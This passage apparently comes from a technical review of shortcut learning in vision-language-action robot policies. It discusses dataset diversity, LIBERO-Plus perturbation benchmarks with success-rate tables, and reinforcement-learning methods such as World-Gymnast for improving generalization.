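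New scenery can change the actions of any policy trained against a single background, including one that uses a pretrained encoder, even if the policy never learned a shortcut. This is a more likely explanation for the poor scores on video backgrounds than a learned shortcut, because the training scenes never varied.

### Shortcuts in vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) use pretraining on a larger scale. They start from a network trained on web images and text, then learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA as combining DINOv2 and a second image encoder with a language model of seven billion parameters. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 intervals and predicts an interval as if it were a word. OpenVLA and π0, another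 widely used VLA, learned robot control by imitation.

Xing and colleagues also studied only policies trained by imitation. They tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection. When the researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with one instruction per camera viewpoint, it learned to follow the viewpoint and ignore the instruction, despite its extensive pretraining.

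They trace such shortcuts to the structure of the data. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories, each with few scenes and little overlap with the others. To measure variety within one part, they compare the feature vectors u and v of random pairs of images:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\big]}$$

With t = 20, even the most varied robot dataset scored several orders of magnitude below ordinary image collections. The exponential exaggerates the difference, since raising every squared distance from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the score by about 3,000. But plots of the features also show the separation between the parts of the collection.

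Adding artificially generated views of each scene from the other camera raised π0's success on new pairings of viewpoint and instruction from 20 to 55 per cent. The extra recordings of a third object raised it more. Xing and colleagues did not test augmentation on the full collection or identify which cues the large policies use.

### Perturbed versions of LIBERO

LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the scene, the robot's starting pose or the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the ten models they tested. RIPT-VLA's training included reinforcement learning, while the others in the table learned by imitation.

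| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's start | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 |

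OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, coped well with new backgrounds. Several other models succeeded almost as often when Fei and colleagues added irrelevant objects, but far less often when the target itself moved. They conclude that the models had memorized positions, a shortcut that a policy can depend on even if it ignores irrelevant objects.

The small loss from reworded instructions was also misleading, because models often ignored the instructions. In one of the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, models tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero.

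Failures under a new camera are more ambiguous, because a policy trained with a fixed camera can legitimately learn where each point in the image lies in the room, and moving the camera makes that knowledge wrong. The wrist camera, which moves with the hand, greatly reduced these failures.

Later models do much better overall, but changes in camera view and starting pose remain difficult. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent success across all the LIBERO-Plus changes and 60.9 per cent with new camera views. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026), trained only on standard LIBERO, reached 94 per cent with new backgrounds and 95 per cent with new lighting, but 66 per cent with new camera views and 61 per cent with new starting poses.

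### Does reinforcement learning help?

Reinforcement learning can expose a robot to situations missing from demonstrations, but it does not necessarily teach the robot which parts of the image to ignore. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on a pick-and-place task with either PPO or further imitation learning, varying the tables, objects and positions during training. The model trained with PPO handled new positions and disturbances much better than the one trained by imitation, and new objects and instructions somewhat better. The two performed about equally well with unfamiliar tables, textures and image noise.

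Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, argue that the reward for completing a task gives little guidance about which visual changes matter. Their method adds two terms to PPO's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{keep}})\big] - \beta\min\!\big(c,\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{alter}})\big]\big)$$

The image o_keep has a new background and no distractors, so the action should stay the same. In o_alter, the target object has moved, so the action should change. The cap c keeps the o_alter term bounded. Across several kinds of visual change in simulation, the method raised average success over ordinary PPO by 16.6 percentage points for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 9.1 points for OpenVLA. The method requires information about which objects matter, and the simulator supplies their outlines.

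Reinforcement learning can also be modified to reward variety among successful behaviours. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Ways to Succeed* that this change improved performance outside the training conditions by 5.3 points for π0 and 2.0 points for π0.5.

World-Gymnast moves the practice into a world model that generates video. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, started with an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained by imitation. From one starting image, the policy and the video model together produce eight imagined attempts, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judges whether each succeeded. Attempt k has a reward r_k of 1 or 0 and an advantage of

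$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54. A success that relied on a misleading cue counts as much as any other.

The next table gives success rates on real robots, in per cent. SIMPLER is a conventional simulator of the same kind of robot.

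| Task | Imitation | Imitation plus imagined successes | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

World-Gymnast did best on three of the four tasks, although it was not trained on these tasks and the SIMPLER policy was. The SIMPLER policy also received partial rewards because it completed too few tasks to learn from success alone, so the simulator was not the only difference. Further training from the starting image of the drawer-closing task raised success on that task from 62 to 100 per cent but generally made the policy worse at other tasks.

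None of these robot tests measured whether World-Gymnast had learned to ignore clutter. Sharma and colleagues also trained a version on starting images with extra objects added by an image editor. Inside the video model, this version succeeded in 78 per cent of the original tasks, compared with 74 per cent for the standard version and 58 per cent for a policy trained by imitation. They judged it the most robust of the three in cluttered scenes, but for those scenes they showed only example runs from the video model and gave no success rates.
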